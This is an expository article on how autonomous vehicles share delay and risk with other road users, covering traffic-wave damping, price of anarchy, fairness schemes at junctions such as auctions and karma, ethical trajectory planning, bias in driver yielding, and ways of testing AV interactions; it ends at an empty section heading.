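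Damping traffic waves is a social dilemma. If all 21 drivers took turns over 21 trips, each would lose 2 seconds on one trip and gain 1 second on each of the other 20. But on any particular trip, each driver does better by leaving the damping to someone else. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes wave-damping as behaving "a little altruistically".

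### The price of anarchy

Economists and computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure how much worse off a group is when its members pursue their own interests without coordinating. It is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

Suppose 100 drivers travel to the same town every morning. The long road always takes 20 minutes. The short road takes one minute for every five cars on it, so it takes 20 minutes only if everyone uses it. Because the short road is never slower, a selfish driver has no reason to choose the long one. All 100 take the short road, and their trips total 2,000 minutes. If half took the long road, the short one would take 10 minutes, and the total would be 50 × 10 + 50 × 20 = 1,500 minutes. The price of anarchy is 2,000/1,500, or about 1.33.

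The better arrangement makes nobody slower, but it would not last, because a driver on the long road could switch and arrive in just over 10 minutes instead of 20. A toll on the short road worth 10 minutes of a driver's time would remove the incentive to switch. That toll equals the total delay each car on the short road causes the others, since each car adds a fifth of a minute to about 50 trips. The penalty that Psarou and colleagues built into their AVs' route choices, described earlier, follows the same principle.

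Drivers who pay the toll are no better off than before, because driving for 10 minutes and paying a toll worth 10 minutes is as bad for them as the old trip. The whole gain is the toll revenue, so who benefits depends on how the authorities spend it.

Fixing a high price of anarchy doesn't always require a payment. Strangers on the narrow street lose 2.7 times as much time as they need to, twice the ratio in the road example, but a convention about who goes first is enough to fix this because following it is in each road user's own interest.

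### Benefits from self-interested AVs

Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, tested whether AVs could improve traffic while each tried to drive faster. They simulated a one-kilometre, three-lane ring road at four traffic densities, with AVs making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the cars. The AVs learned by trial and error when to change lanes. Each AV's reward was its own speed, minus a penalty for each lane change. Standard traffic formulas controlled the rest of the AVs' driving and everything the human-driven cars did.

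The researchers use "collective rationality" to mean group cooperation that emerges while each driver pursues their own interests. In their theory, this is a Nash equilibrium in which AVs and human-driven cars travel separately and neither group could go faster without slowing the other. In the simulation, they checked whether each group was at least as fast as it was when a standard formula also controlled the AVs' lane changes.

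The results passed this test only approximately. The human-driven cars were at most 1% slower than before, but the AVs were up to 4% slower in some of the 12 combinations of density and AV share. Chen and colleagues consider this close enough. The maximum flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles per hour in each lane, which is a few per cent of a freeway lane's capacity.

The improvement came from AVs and human-driven cars sorting themselves into different lanes. The AVs changed lanes less often and gathered in the left and middle lanes, while human-driven cars changed lanes more and moved to the right. Sorting saves space because the simulated AVs kept a minimum gap of 1 second behind another AV but 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven car. Human-driven cars kept at least 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle. If half the cars are AVs and they mix at random, the average minimum gap is 1.31 seconds. If the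 two groups separate completely, it falls to 1.25 seconds, which leaves room for about 5% more cars.

The result therefore depends on several conditions:

- **AVs must gain from following other AVs.** If they kept the same gap behind every vehicle, sorting would save no space.
- **Traffic must be fairly dense but still moving.** In the lightest traffic with the fewest AVs, the cars did not sort themselves, because they already had enough room. The researchers left out fully congested traffic because their theory suggests that the effect is unlikely there.
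- **The AVs must behave alike.** All of them belonged to one imaginary company and shared one neural network.

The AVs' reward was also not purely selfish. It included a penalty for changing lanes, which Chen and colleagues say partly reflects the effect on surrounding traffic. They think this penalty helped start the sorting. A selfish AV could have a similar penalty because its passenger might dislike frequent lane changes, but the study doesn't show what happens without one.

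The sorting could break down if people drive differently from the simulated drivers. Those drivers moved right when AVs filled the other lanes, but real drivers might stay on the left or cut into the line of AVs. At 25 metres per second, a 1-second gap is 25 metres long, more than three times the median gap that drivers accepted in front of Waymo's cars. When a human-driven car cuts in, it replaces a 1-second gap with two gaps totalling 2.75 seconds. The AVs might also make poor decisions around people who drive differently from those they trained with, as Valiente and colleagues' altruistic AVs did around aggressive drivers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest repeating the work with lane changes learned from real drivers.

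*Evidence and quantification of cooperation of driving agents in mixed traffic flow* (Chen, 2024) offers some support from recordings of real traffic. It found signs of the same collective cooperation between human-driven cars and trucks on Interstate 80 in California. Drivers can therefore sort themselves without direction. But a truck is easy to recognise and differs greatly from a car, while an AV may look and drive much like the cars around it.

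### When self-interest is enough

An AV that joins a line of other AVs can use the space this saves, so this sorting may need no outside reward. Modest smoothing of traffic may not need one either, if the driver or company pays for the fuel. Ji and colleagues estimate that trucks could save 26% to 32% of their fuel with a gap of up to 161 metres, compared with about 11% for cars, and suggest that truck operators could be early adopters. These estimates are for petrol and diesel engines. An electric robotaxi recovers some energy whenever it brakes, so its owner has less to gain.

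Private savings are probably too small to motivate carmakers to program larger gaps. Lee and colleagues note that commercial driving assistance mainly serves safety and comfort, and does little for traffic efficiency. If a carmaker programmed longer gaps, other drivers would cut in front of its customers, while much of the benefit of smoother traffic would go to other people. Requiring all new cruise control systems to damp traffic waves would solve this, because no carmaker could attract customers by leaving the feature out. Regulators could test for the feature on a track, but they could hardly enforce the same habit among human drivers.

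A payment makes more sense when only a few cars need to act. In the example above, a payment worth more to a driver than 2 seconds would persuade them to leave the gap, and the drivers behind would gain 20 seconds. Whoever paid would need evidence that the car had damped a wave, or companies could collect the money just for driving slowly. The cameras on Interstate 24 could provide that evidence, but they cover only about four miles of road.

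A large fleet has a further reason to smooth traffic, because some of the cars behind are its own. If a company owns 2.5% of the traffic and one of its cars gives up 2 seconds to leave a gap, its other cars gain a total of only half a second on average, so it has no reason to do so. Above 10%, the company saves more time than it gives up. One dominant company might therefore smooth traffic voluntarily, while ten companies with 5% each would not, even though together they would own half the cars on the road. Those ten would need a common policy, set by agreement or by law.

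## Fairness: who waits and who bears the risk

A policy that speeds up traffic overall can still make the same people wait every time. Whether that is fair depends on which of at least four common meanings of fairness is used. Suppose an AV is in a line of cars on a main road, and someone is waiting to pull out of a side road.

Under **equal treatment**, the AV applies the same rule to everybody. The main road has priority, so the AV drives on, no matter who is waiting or for how long. Under **equal delay**, the AV compares how much time people have lost. If the side-road driver has waited a minute and nobody on the main road has waited, the AV stops to let the driver out. **Priority by need** depends on why people are travelling. The AV stops for an ambulance, and perhaps for a parent taking a sick child to hospital, but not for someone out for a drive. **Fair sharing of risk** concerns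 who could get hurt. If the person waiting is a cyclist who might try to cross through a short gap, the AV slows to lengthen the gap, even though this slightly raises the chance that the car behind will hit the AV.

An AV arriving at a junction can usually detect which road has priority, but not how long the other driver has been waiting, let alone why they are travelling. Several of the proposals below therefore rely on a computer at the junction or on records kept for each car from one junction to the next.

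### One car against thirty

Suppose 30 cars are queuing on the main road and one is waiting on the side road, and each takes 2 seconds to clear the junction. If the side-road car goes first, it delays each of the others by 2 seconds, or 60 seconds in total. If it goes last, its driver waits 60 seconds. The total delay is the same, but letting the side-road car go first spreads it across 30 people who barely notice it, instead of leaving one driver to bear it all.

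These figures count only the delay that traffic from one road causes on the other. Both orders produce the same set of total waiting times, because 31 cars clearing the junction one by one always wait 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 60 seconds.

One way to measure the burden is by the longest delay that anyone suffers. Another is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It compares every person's delay with every other person's:

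*G* = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2 × *n*² × average delay)

*G* is 0 when everyone has the same delay and close to 1 when one person has all of it. If the side-road car goes last, the sum is 2 × 30 × 60 = 3,600 and the denominator is 2 × 31 × 60 = 3,720, so *G* is 0.97. If it goes first, the sum is 2 × 30 × 2 = 120 and the denominator is the same, so *G* is 0.03.

Now suppose that interrupting the main road costs each car still queuing there another second, because the queue has to stop and start again:

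| When the side-road car goes | Total delay | Longest delay | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 s | 3 s | 0.03 |
| After ten main-road cars | 80 s | 20 s | 0.46 |
| Last | 60 s | 60 s | 0.97 |

The most efficient choice is now to make one person wait for everybody else, but letting that person go first still scores better on the other two measures. A cap on waiting would be a reasonable compromise. A controller that minimised total delay but let nobody wait longer than 20 seconds would choose the middle row. The Gini coefficient is a poor target on its own, because it would be a perfect 0 if all 31 drivers waited ten minutes.

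Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *FairSCOSCA*, match such measures to schools of moral philosophy. Utilitarians look at the total delay, egalitarians at the Gini coefficient, and followers of John Rawls at the longest delay, since it falls on whoever is worst off. The economist John Harsanyi favoured the best average, which ranks the three orders as the total does because the number of cars is fixed. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026), a study of motorway on-ramps, adds Aristotle's idea that outcomes should be proportional to contributions, and measures it by weighting each ramp's delay by its demand.

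Riehl and colleagues simulated five junctions with traffic lights in Esslingen, Germany. Under a standard adaptive system, the median delay was 115 seconds for drivers starting on the main road and 138 for those from side roads. When the lights took account of how long cars on the opposing roads had already waited, average delay fell from 127 to 114 seconds, the longest delay from 878 to 852 seconds, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.509 to 0.499. The change mostly made traffic faster and only slightly more equal. Median delay fell more for main-road drivers than for side-road drivers, which widened the gap between them to 31 seconds, although the gap between the two groups' average delays narrowed. A controller in *Fair and Safe* (2025) reduced inequality more in simulation, with Gini coefficients of 0.09 to 0.11 compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for the baseline.

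### First come, first served

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposed replacing traffic lights with reservations. An approaching AV sends the junction's computer its expected arrival time, speed and size. The computer divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the AV's path across them. If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same times, the computer confirms the reservation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the AV slows down and sends another.

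This is a simple form of equal treatment. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) notes that the policy also needs very little information. In the example, the side-road car's place in the order would depend only on when it sent its request.

The details still affect who waits. In early simulations, the car at the front of a lane sometimes failed to get a booking and slowed down. Cars behind it, expecting to speed up soon, then booked the tiles it needed, though they couldn't use them while they were stuck behind it. This could happen many times in a row. To prevent it, Dresner and Stone had the computer turn down requests from cars behind a refused car in the same lane until that car got its booking. They also required that every vehicle should eventually cross, "even if it is better for the rest" to leave it stranded. A controller that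 only minimised total delay would not meet this requirement, because a car on a side road might never go if the main road never emptied.

To accommodate human drivers, Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights but let AVs with a booking cross on red. They present the design's advantages as an incentive to adopt AVs. The design also means people who can't afford an AV would wait at a red light while AVs drove through.

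Keeping strictly to arrival order adds some delay, because cars cross more efficiently in groups and forming a group usually means letting someone go out of turn. Ghori, Adil and colleagues (2025), in *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows*, simulated two streams of AVs crossing without lights. In the busiest traffic, with a central computer taking control 80 metres from the junction, a penalty for changing the order cut the number of cars crossing out of turn from 572 to 261 and raised total delay by 8%. In the lightest traffic, total delay rose by 5%.

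### Selling priority

First come, first served ignores how much a delay matters to each person, and an auction is one way to find out. *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) examines a scheme by Matteo Vasirani and Sascha Ossowski in which each car includes a sealed bid in its request to cross a junction. When requests conflict, the junction's computer searches for the most valuable set of bids it can accept together, and the winners pay what they bid.

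In simulation, drivers who bid more crossed sooner, but average delay was higher than under first come, first served because the computer no longer maximized the number of cars getting through. Even a driver with an unlimited budget could be delayed by a poorer one in front. When minimum prices across a network of junctions rose and fell with demand, traffic spread over more routes and average travel time was lower than under first come, first served.

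The main objection to auctions is that a bid reflects wealth as well as need. Suppose one driver will lose a job by arriving late but can only afford to bid €1, while another is mildly bored and bids €2. The auction lets the bored driver go first, although waiting would harm the other driver far more.

Santos and colleagues raise a similar objection based on Spanish law, which treats roads as public property that everyone has an equal right to use. The original scheme required every car to pay to cross, so they conclude that it would violate freedom of movement where no free route exists. They want the computer to offer a free crossing after a stated wait, cap the price, and let emergency vehicles through first without charge. Discounts could depend on income or the number of passengers. They consider the scheme compatible with equality and free movement if such changes are made, since European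 law already allows tolls. However, people with little money would still wait longest, because the free crossing requires a longer wait.

A controller could instead judge need directly. *LIDSA* (2026) describes a controller that considers vehicles' intent and priority rather than the order of their requests, and uses a rule-based check for safety. This would work well for an ambulance, whose status is easy to verify. But on ordinary trips, as described earlier, every road user has a reason to claim urgency if they can do so without penalty.

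### Karma

In *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) propose that a car in a hurry give up karma, rather than money, to go first. Each car has a karma balance, a whole number from 0 to 12. When two cars meet at a junction, each bids some of its karma. The higher bidder goes first and gives its bid to the other car. Ties are settled at random.

Suppose car A has 7 karma and is in a hurry, while car B has 5 and is not. A bids 4 and B bids 0, so A goes first and gives B 4 karma, leaving A with 3 and B with 9. Next week B is late and meets car C, which has 6. B can bid 7 and be sure to go first. B let A go first and now gets priority over a stranger in return, which rarely happens in ordinary traffic. If B had started with 10 karma, A would have given B only 2, since no balance can exceed 12.

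A car that isn't in a hurry does best by bidding 0, because it loses nothing by waiting and may gain karma. A car in a hurry must decide how much karma to keep for later. Exaggerating urgency uses up karma the car may need later, so nobody has to check whether a trip is really urgent.

Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars meeting in random pairs, about 100 times each. Each car was in a hurry in half of its meetings, and it lost 3 points for waiting in those meetings and none for waiting in the others. If the car that goes first is chosen at random, the average loss is 1.5 points per meeting, because the car that waits is in a hurry half the time. With a controller that had information about which cars were in a hurry, cars would lose points only when both were, and the average loss would be 0.75.

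The researchers calculated how self-interested cars would bid at a Nash equilibrium. When each future meeting counted 85% as much as the one before it, the cars were nearly as efficient as the all-knowing controller. They also shared the burden of waiting more evenly than a controller that considered only urgency. Cars that gave future meetings no weight bid all their karma whenever they were in a hurry and did much worse, though still better than chance.

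Karma answers the objection about wealth as long as people can't buy karma. *CARMA* (2022) applies non-tradable credits to commuters at a bottleneck and finds that these credits treat people on different incomes more equally than tolls or tradable credits do. It concedes that the bidding would be hard to implement and less intuitive for commuters. The study also mentions that when Chinese cities rationed driving by number plate, wealthy people bought extra cars. They could do the same to get more karma if every car had its own balance, so each person should probably have one balance instead.

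In the simulation, everyone was also in a hurry equally often. In practice, a carer who rushes between patients every day would soon run out of karma, while someone who is late once a month would always have plenty. Karma therefore compares the urgency of a trip with that of the same person's other trips, rather than comparing different people's needs. It also decides priority between only two cars at a time. If the driver of the first of the 30 main-road cars let the side-road car in, that driver would collect all the karma, although the 29 drivers behind would lose just as much time.

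### Merging at a work zone

Where roadworks close a lane, the cars in it have to merge into the open one. Jiang, Xie and Evans (2023), in *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, point out that minimising total travel time can mean requiring drivers in the open lane to give way repeatedly, so that they bear a disproportionate share of the delay. The researchers compared several rules by which an AV could decide whether to let another car in, all based on speed:

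- **Utilitarian:** yield if the merging car would gain more speed than the yielding car would lose.
- **Maximin:** yield if the slower of the two cars would end up faster than the slower one is now.
- **Egalitarian:** yield if the two cars' speeds would end up closer to the average for all traffic.

Suppose yielding would slow an AV from 15 to 7 metres per second and let the merging car speed up from 3 to 8. The utilitarian AV does not yield, because the two cars' combined speed would fall by 3 metres per second. The maximin AV yields, because the lower of the two speeds would rise from 3 to 7.

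Two further rules used a fixed courtesy threshold. An "egoist" AV yielded if it would lose less speed than the threshold. An "altruist" AV yielded only if the *other* car would gain less speed than the threshold, so, despite its name, it refused to yield to the cars that would gain most. This may explain why moderate and heavy traffic moved faster with egoists than with altruists.

Jiang and colleagues simulated a freeway used only by AVs, with a work zone and several busy stretches where cars join and leave. The utilitarian rule did best on speed, safety and fairness. The egalitarian rule failed in heavy traffic, even by the researchers' own measure of equality. For example, average speed might drop to 5 metres per second while a car stuck at 3 wants to join a lane moving at 9. Letting it in would take its speed from 2 below the average to 4 above, which is further from the average, so the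 egalitarian AV refuses. The merging car stays stuck, the average falls further, and AVs then refuse even more often.

The study doesn't settle whether the utilitarian rule is fair to drivers in the open lane. Its main fairness measure is a Gini coefficient of speeds at each moment, which doesn't track how often each car has yielded. A driver who lets in ten cars could lose far more time than one who lets in none, and the measure wouldn't show it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AVs could earn credits for yielding and spend them later, much like karma. They also warn against selling gaps, since a car might slow down on purpose to open an attractive gap and charge a high price for it.

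Under the University of Sydney's "micro pricing" proposal, described earlier, an AV might weigh delays by the number of people affected. In the example of the 30 cars, each carrying one person, letting a lone side-road driver out first delays the people on the main road by a total of 90 seconds and saves the driver 60, so the driver waits. If the side-road vehicle is a bus carrying 20 people, making it wait adds 1,200 person-seconds of delay, so the bus goes first. But someone who drives alone from the same side road every morning would always have to give way, unless the rule also limited how long anyone could wait. The university calls priority "a political decision" and says its rules would need social agreement.

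### How a path shares out risk

An AV also distributes risk whenever it chooses where to drive. If it moves left to give a cyclist more room, it comes closer to whoever is on the left. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), planners usually consider risk only from the AV's own perspective.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that calculates a risk for every road user on every path it evaluates. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends largely on how much a collision would change each party's speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes about 94% of the change and the car 6%. The harm calculation also includes the angle and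 area of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but age and gender are deliberately left out.

The following example is invented, and its risks are in millionths. An AV comes up behind a cyclist, and a pedestrian is standing on a traffic island to the left.

| Path | AV's passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Average | Average difference between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
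| Pass midway between them | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Stay behind the cyclist | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The first two paths have the same average risk but share it differently, just as the two orders at the junction shared out the same 60 seconds. The planner combines five principles to choose:

- **Maximum acceptable risk:** rule out any path above a set limit, unless no other path is available.
- **Overall risk:** prefer a low average.
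- **Equality:** prefer small differences between people.
- **Priority for the worst-off:** prefer paths on which the worst possible injury is less severe, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** give less weight in the average to the risk of people who create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

The planner adds up the last four with adjustable weights, along with penalties for lost time and discomfort. With a limit of 4 millionths for any one person, the AV in the example would have to stay behind the cyclist. With a limit of 6 millionths, it could also pass midway between them if the time saved outweighed the extra risk. A very low limit would bring back the freezing robot problem, since every path carries some risk.

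Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish one that minimised only the AV's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the AV's were similar under both planners, but those of other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the ethical one. Simulated crashes also caused less harm overall under the ethical planner, but for some groups the harm was about equal, and there were few crashes. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the AV's passengers under the ethical planner, because a collision injures them more.

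The test left out responsibility, the most contentious principle, because the simulated road users didn't react to the AV. The researchers hope this principle will discourage people from running in front of AVs that are bound to stop. But they acknowledge that an AV can't tell whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or fleeing an attacker. They weighted the other principles equally for the test and leave the final weights to public agreement.

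### Whom human drivers stop for

Many AVs learn partly from recordings of human driving, and human drivers don't give way to everyone equally. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had three Black men and three white men take turns waiting at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights. Over 88 trials, the Black men waited 32% longer than the white men, and twice as many cars passed them before one stopped. The researchers did not interview the drivers, and they caution in the Association for Psychological Science's *Racial Bias Extends to the Crosswalk* that the experiment can't show where the bias comes from.

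Coughenour, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes*, compared how drivers treated a Black woman and a white woman at two crosswalks. At the crosswalk in a high-income area, more cars drove through while the Black woman was in the road than while the white woman was. Denning reports in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* that race made no significant difference at the low-income crosswalk. Because the study used only one pedestrian of each race, drivers may have been responding to some other difference between the two women. But its findings agree with the earlier experiment, which other researchers have since repeated elsewhere, according to NITC, a transport research programme at Portland State University.

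None of these studies tested an AV, but AVs could learn the same bias from human drivers. Suppose the drivers in a set of recordings stop for six in ten white pedestrians and four in ten Black ones. A program trained to match those drivers may learn the difference if its camera images reveal pedestrians' race. Peng and colleagues' proposal to make AVs statistically indistinguishable from human drivers would preserve the bias if applied to crosswalks.

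Removing race from the data might not solve this. A program that receives only positions and speeds could still learn that drivers rarely stop at certain crosswalks, and those may be the ones that Black pedestrians use most. People whom drivers often ignore may also learn to stand further back from the kerb, and an AV could then predict that they don't intend to cross.

Equal treatment is the best of the four ideas here, because the right behaviour doesn't depend on how drivers have behaved. Developers can program an AV to stop for anyone waiting at a crosswalk and use human recordings only to learn how to brake smoothly. The AV must also be equally good at detecting everyone who is waiting.

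## How to test an AV's conduct toward others

Programming an AV to stop for everyone at a crosswalk doesn't guarantee that it will. Someone has to observe how it deals with other road users and measure the result. Testers can do this in four main ways, which differ in who the AV meets and whether they can respond to it:

| Test | Who the AV meets | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
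| Replayed recording | Road users repeating what they once did | Rule-breaking, poor lane-keeping, failure to avoid people who ignore the AV | Any effect the AV has on others |
| Reactive simulation | Software that responds to the AV | Delay and braking the AV causes, over thousands of runs | What people feel, and reactions the software lacks |
| Human participants | People in a simulator or on a test track | Real reactions, attention, sense of safety | Rare events and habits that take months to form |
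| Public-road logs | Ordinary road users | Behaviour with real consequences, and patterns across places | What would have happened without the AV |

### Why recorded drivers can't negotiate

In a replay test, the AV drives through a simulated copy of a real scene while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. Suppose the recording comes from a narrow street where a northbound driver went first and a southbound driver waited 4 seconds. Testers put an AV in the northbound driver's place. If the AV hesitates, the southbound car still sets off after 4 seconds and drives into it. If the AV stops to offer the southbound driver priority, that driver still waits the full 4 seconds. Recorded drivers can't accept an offer, refuse a request or lose patience, so testers can't use them to study negotiation.

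Replay also can't show whether an AV is discourteous. The southbound driver loses 4 seconds in every run, so a tester comparing a polite AV with a pushy one would find that both delay other people equally.

Some crashes in replay would not happen on a road. If an AV brakes where the original driver didn't, the recorded car behind may run into it. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving systems in scenes rebuilt from recordings and found that replay inflated the collision rate while undercounting the collisions the systems caused. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replayed traffic around AVs that had left their recorded paths, and at least one vehicle collided with the AV in 83% of 2,636 scenes. The new paths were chosen to force a reaction, so replay would fail less often in ordinary tests.

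Researchers still use replay partly because it gives them a fixed standard. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes training an AV by comparing its path with a recorded human drive. If the other cars reacted to the AV, the human's path might no longer suit the situation.

### Simulated drivers that react

In a reactive simulation, software drives the other cars. Many simulations use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap in front of it:

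acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*g*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, *v*₀ the driver's desired speed, *g* the desired gap and *s* the actual gap. Suppose a simulated driver is travelling at 10 metres per second, wants to travel at 15, wants a 16-metre gap and can accelerate at 1 m/s². An AV cuts in at the same speed, leaving 8 metres. The formula gives 1 − 0.2 − 4, so the driver brakes at 3.2 m/s². The simulated driver would brake like this for any car and never closes a gap to keep one out. An AV that barges in will therefore look more successful in this test than it would be among people.

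Researchers can instead train the simulated drivers on recordings of people, as in *nuPlan-R* (2025), which replaces the rule-based drivers in a widely used set of planning tests. They then have to check that the trained drivers react properly. A popular test, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. But the simulator controls both the AV and everyone else, so it can coordinate their movements to avoid collisions.

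Zhang and colleagues tested a simulator by giving it AV paths generated by a separate planner. They discarded paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road or barely affected anyone, and checked the rest by hand. They counted the simulated drivers' collisions, departures from the road, wrong-way driving and physically impossible movements. These measures can show that a simulated driver reacted safely, but not that a person would have reacted the same way, so a simulated driver that stopped for everybody could score well.

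Pedestrians are harder to simulate. In *AETHER*, the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road depends on the gap in traffic, whether the approaching vehicle is yielding, how long the pedestrian has waited and several other factors. The researchers estimated most of these effects from recordings, but the recordings contained few cases of yielding, so they assumed a value for the effect of yielding. A test of how these pedestrians respond to a yielding AV would therefore partly reflect that assumption.

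Putting a person in the simulation avoids such guesses, but people don't drive exactly the same way twice. In *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), a human driver changed lanes suddenly, stopped in front of an AV and blocked its path. The researchers recorded this driving and replayed it against different planners. This gave every planner the same test, but the recorded driver couldn't respond to the AV.

### The Delft experiment

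Researchers at Delft University of Technology let people respond freely. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, they note that engineers usually test such controllers on simulated drivers and report mainly technical results. They propose judging an AV in four domains:

- **Interaction effect:** how the encounter leaves the human driver feeling, including their trust, comfort and sense of safety.
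- **Interaction perception:** whether the driver finds the AV understandable, predictable and socially appropriate.
- **Interaction effort:** how much attention and mental work the encounter takes.
- **Interaction ability:** how well the AV performs, for example whether it merges without a collision.

In one experiment, 20 people worked in pairs. Each person had a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals, and each pair shared a virtual road. In trials between two people, one drove on a single-lane highway while the other joined from a ramp. Cruise control held both cars' speeds until the merging lane began, when both drivers took over.

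After ten practice runs, each person drove 40 trials, 20 with the other participant and 20 with an AV, half from the highway and half from the ramp. The researchers told them they would meet only each other, and gave them noise-cancelling headphones so they couldn't talk. The AV used a modified version of Sadigh and colleagues' controller, which plans by predicting the human driver's response.

The researchers chose one measure for each domain:

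| Domain | Measure | Result with the AV, compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Collisions | About 3% of trials, compared with 1% |
| Effort | Total time spent looking at the other car | Longer, from both the highway and the ramp |
| Effect | Sense of safety at the end of the merge, reported with buttons on the steering wheel | Drivers felt safe less often and unsafe more often |
| Perception | Questionnaire after the trials | Many described the AVs as unpredictable or aggressive |

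The difference in looking time was statistically significant, but the difference in collisions was not. There were 11 collisions with the AV and three between people. If the AV and a person were equally dangerous, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The study therefore doesn't establish either that the AV was more dangerous than a person or that it was as safe.

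Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, although nobody had told them that the green and grey ones were AVs. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Another called the AVs "aggressive, reckless". Seven said they had responded by driving more cautiously, and five by taking the initiative. The cautious drivers may have prevented some collisions, so the AVs' collision record may partly reflect how other people drove.

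The simulator had no rear-view mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads to check on the other car. This probably affected looking times with both people and AVs, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. The length of the merge might explain it, because the researchers added up looking time until the merge ended, and a slower merge would give a higher total even if drivers spent the same share of it looking. Someone who had a bad encounter with a green car could also have watched the next green one more closely, and the questionnaire's mention of colours may have prompted people to report differences.

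Most participants were students and researchers at Delft who already knew something about AVs. The team also tested only one controller, retuned for the simulator, in one kind of merge. The Delft study is therefore good evidence that an AV can have an acceptable collision record and still be difficult for the people around it to deal with, but it can't show how common this is.

### Who did the avoiding?

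If people make room for a badly behaved AV, its record may look as good as a considerate one's. Wenzel and Probst (2025) demonstrated this for robots among pedestrians in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*. They simulated a robot and a person starting 20 metres apart, each heading for the other's starting point. Each either made room for the other or carried on as if alone.

| Who makes room | Robot's peak acceleration (m/s²) | Clearance (m) | Shortest time to collision (s) | Conflict intensity | Robot's responsibility | Person's responsibility |
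|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the person | 0 | 1.18 | 3.63 | 4.91 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the robot | 0.14 | 1.18 | 3.63 | 4.91 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.05 | 1.54 | 4.79 | 3.89 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Clearance and time to collision are the same whether the robot or the person does all the avoiding. A robot that leaves the avoiding to people has the smoothest ride, because it never changes speed or direction. It would therefore score higher than a robot that gives way on a test that rewards smooth movement.

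The last three columns are Wenzel and Probst's proposed measures. They start from *d*, the distance at which the two would pass if both kept their present speed and direction. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the radii of the robot and the person, then:

conflict potential = max(0, 1 − *d*/(*r*₁ + *r*₂))

The potential for conflict between two road users is 1 when they are on a direct collision course and 0 once they will miss each other. **Conflict intensity** is the sum of this potential over time, so it is lower when they resolve the conflict early. **Responsibility** is the share of the initial potential that each road user removes by changing speed or direction.

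Suppose the robot and the person each have a radius of 1 metre and are heading straight for each other, so the potential is 1. After 3 seconds the robot veers slightly, so they would pass with their centres half a metre apart, and the potential falls to 0.75. Two seconds later the person steps well aside and it falls to 0. The intensity is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 4.5. The robot's responsibility is 0.25 and the person's is 0.75.

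One such encounter proves little, but a robot that averaged 0.1 over thousands of encounters would be leaving other people to do nearly all the avoiding. The measure could also be useful for AVs, although Wenzel and Probst tested it only in simple simulations with two agents. On a road, testers would also need to know who had priority, because a driver who yields at a stop sign may rightly do all the avoiding.

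The formula also fails in a stand-off. It calculates *d* from the movement of one party relative to the other, so it produces no value when two cars have stopped nose to nose. A tester would have to time stand-offs separately.

### Bad merges without crashes

Hard braking is simpler to measure than responsibility, and it can also reveal conduct that a collision count misses. *RACE-SM* reports tests of a simulated car that joins a highway from a ramp. The researcher trained versions with different social value orientation (SVO) angles and ran each through 100 merges in medium traffic:

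| | Selfish (0°) | Balanced (45°) | Altruistic (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Someone braked hard | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Merged far from the middle of the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |

One collision in 100 merges is too few to distinguish the selfish car from the others. But someone braked hard in nearly one in ten of its merges, and in 5% it pulled in ahead of a faster car that would have hit it within 10 seconds if neither had changed speed. The altruistic car instead often merged too fast for the car in front, and it had to brake hard itself in four of its seven merges that involved hard braking.

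The surrounding drivers followed the IDM formula, so these percentages don't predict what would happen on a real ramp, but they do show how much a collision count can leave out. The paper notes that other studies of automated merging rarely report the effect on surrounding vehicles, so its car could be compared with theirs only on collisions.

### What the 2026 benchmarks score

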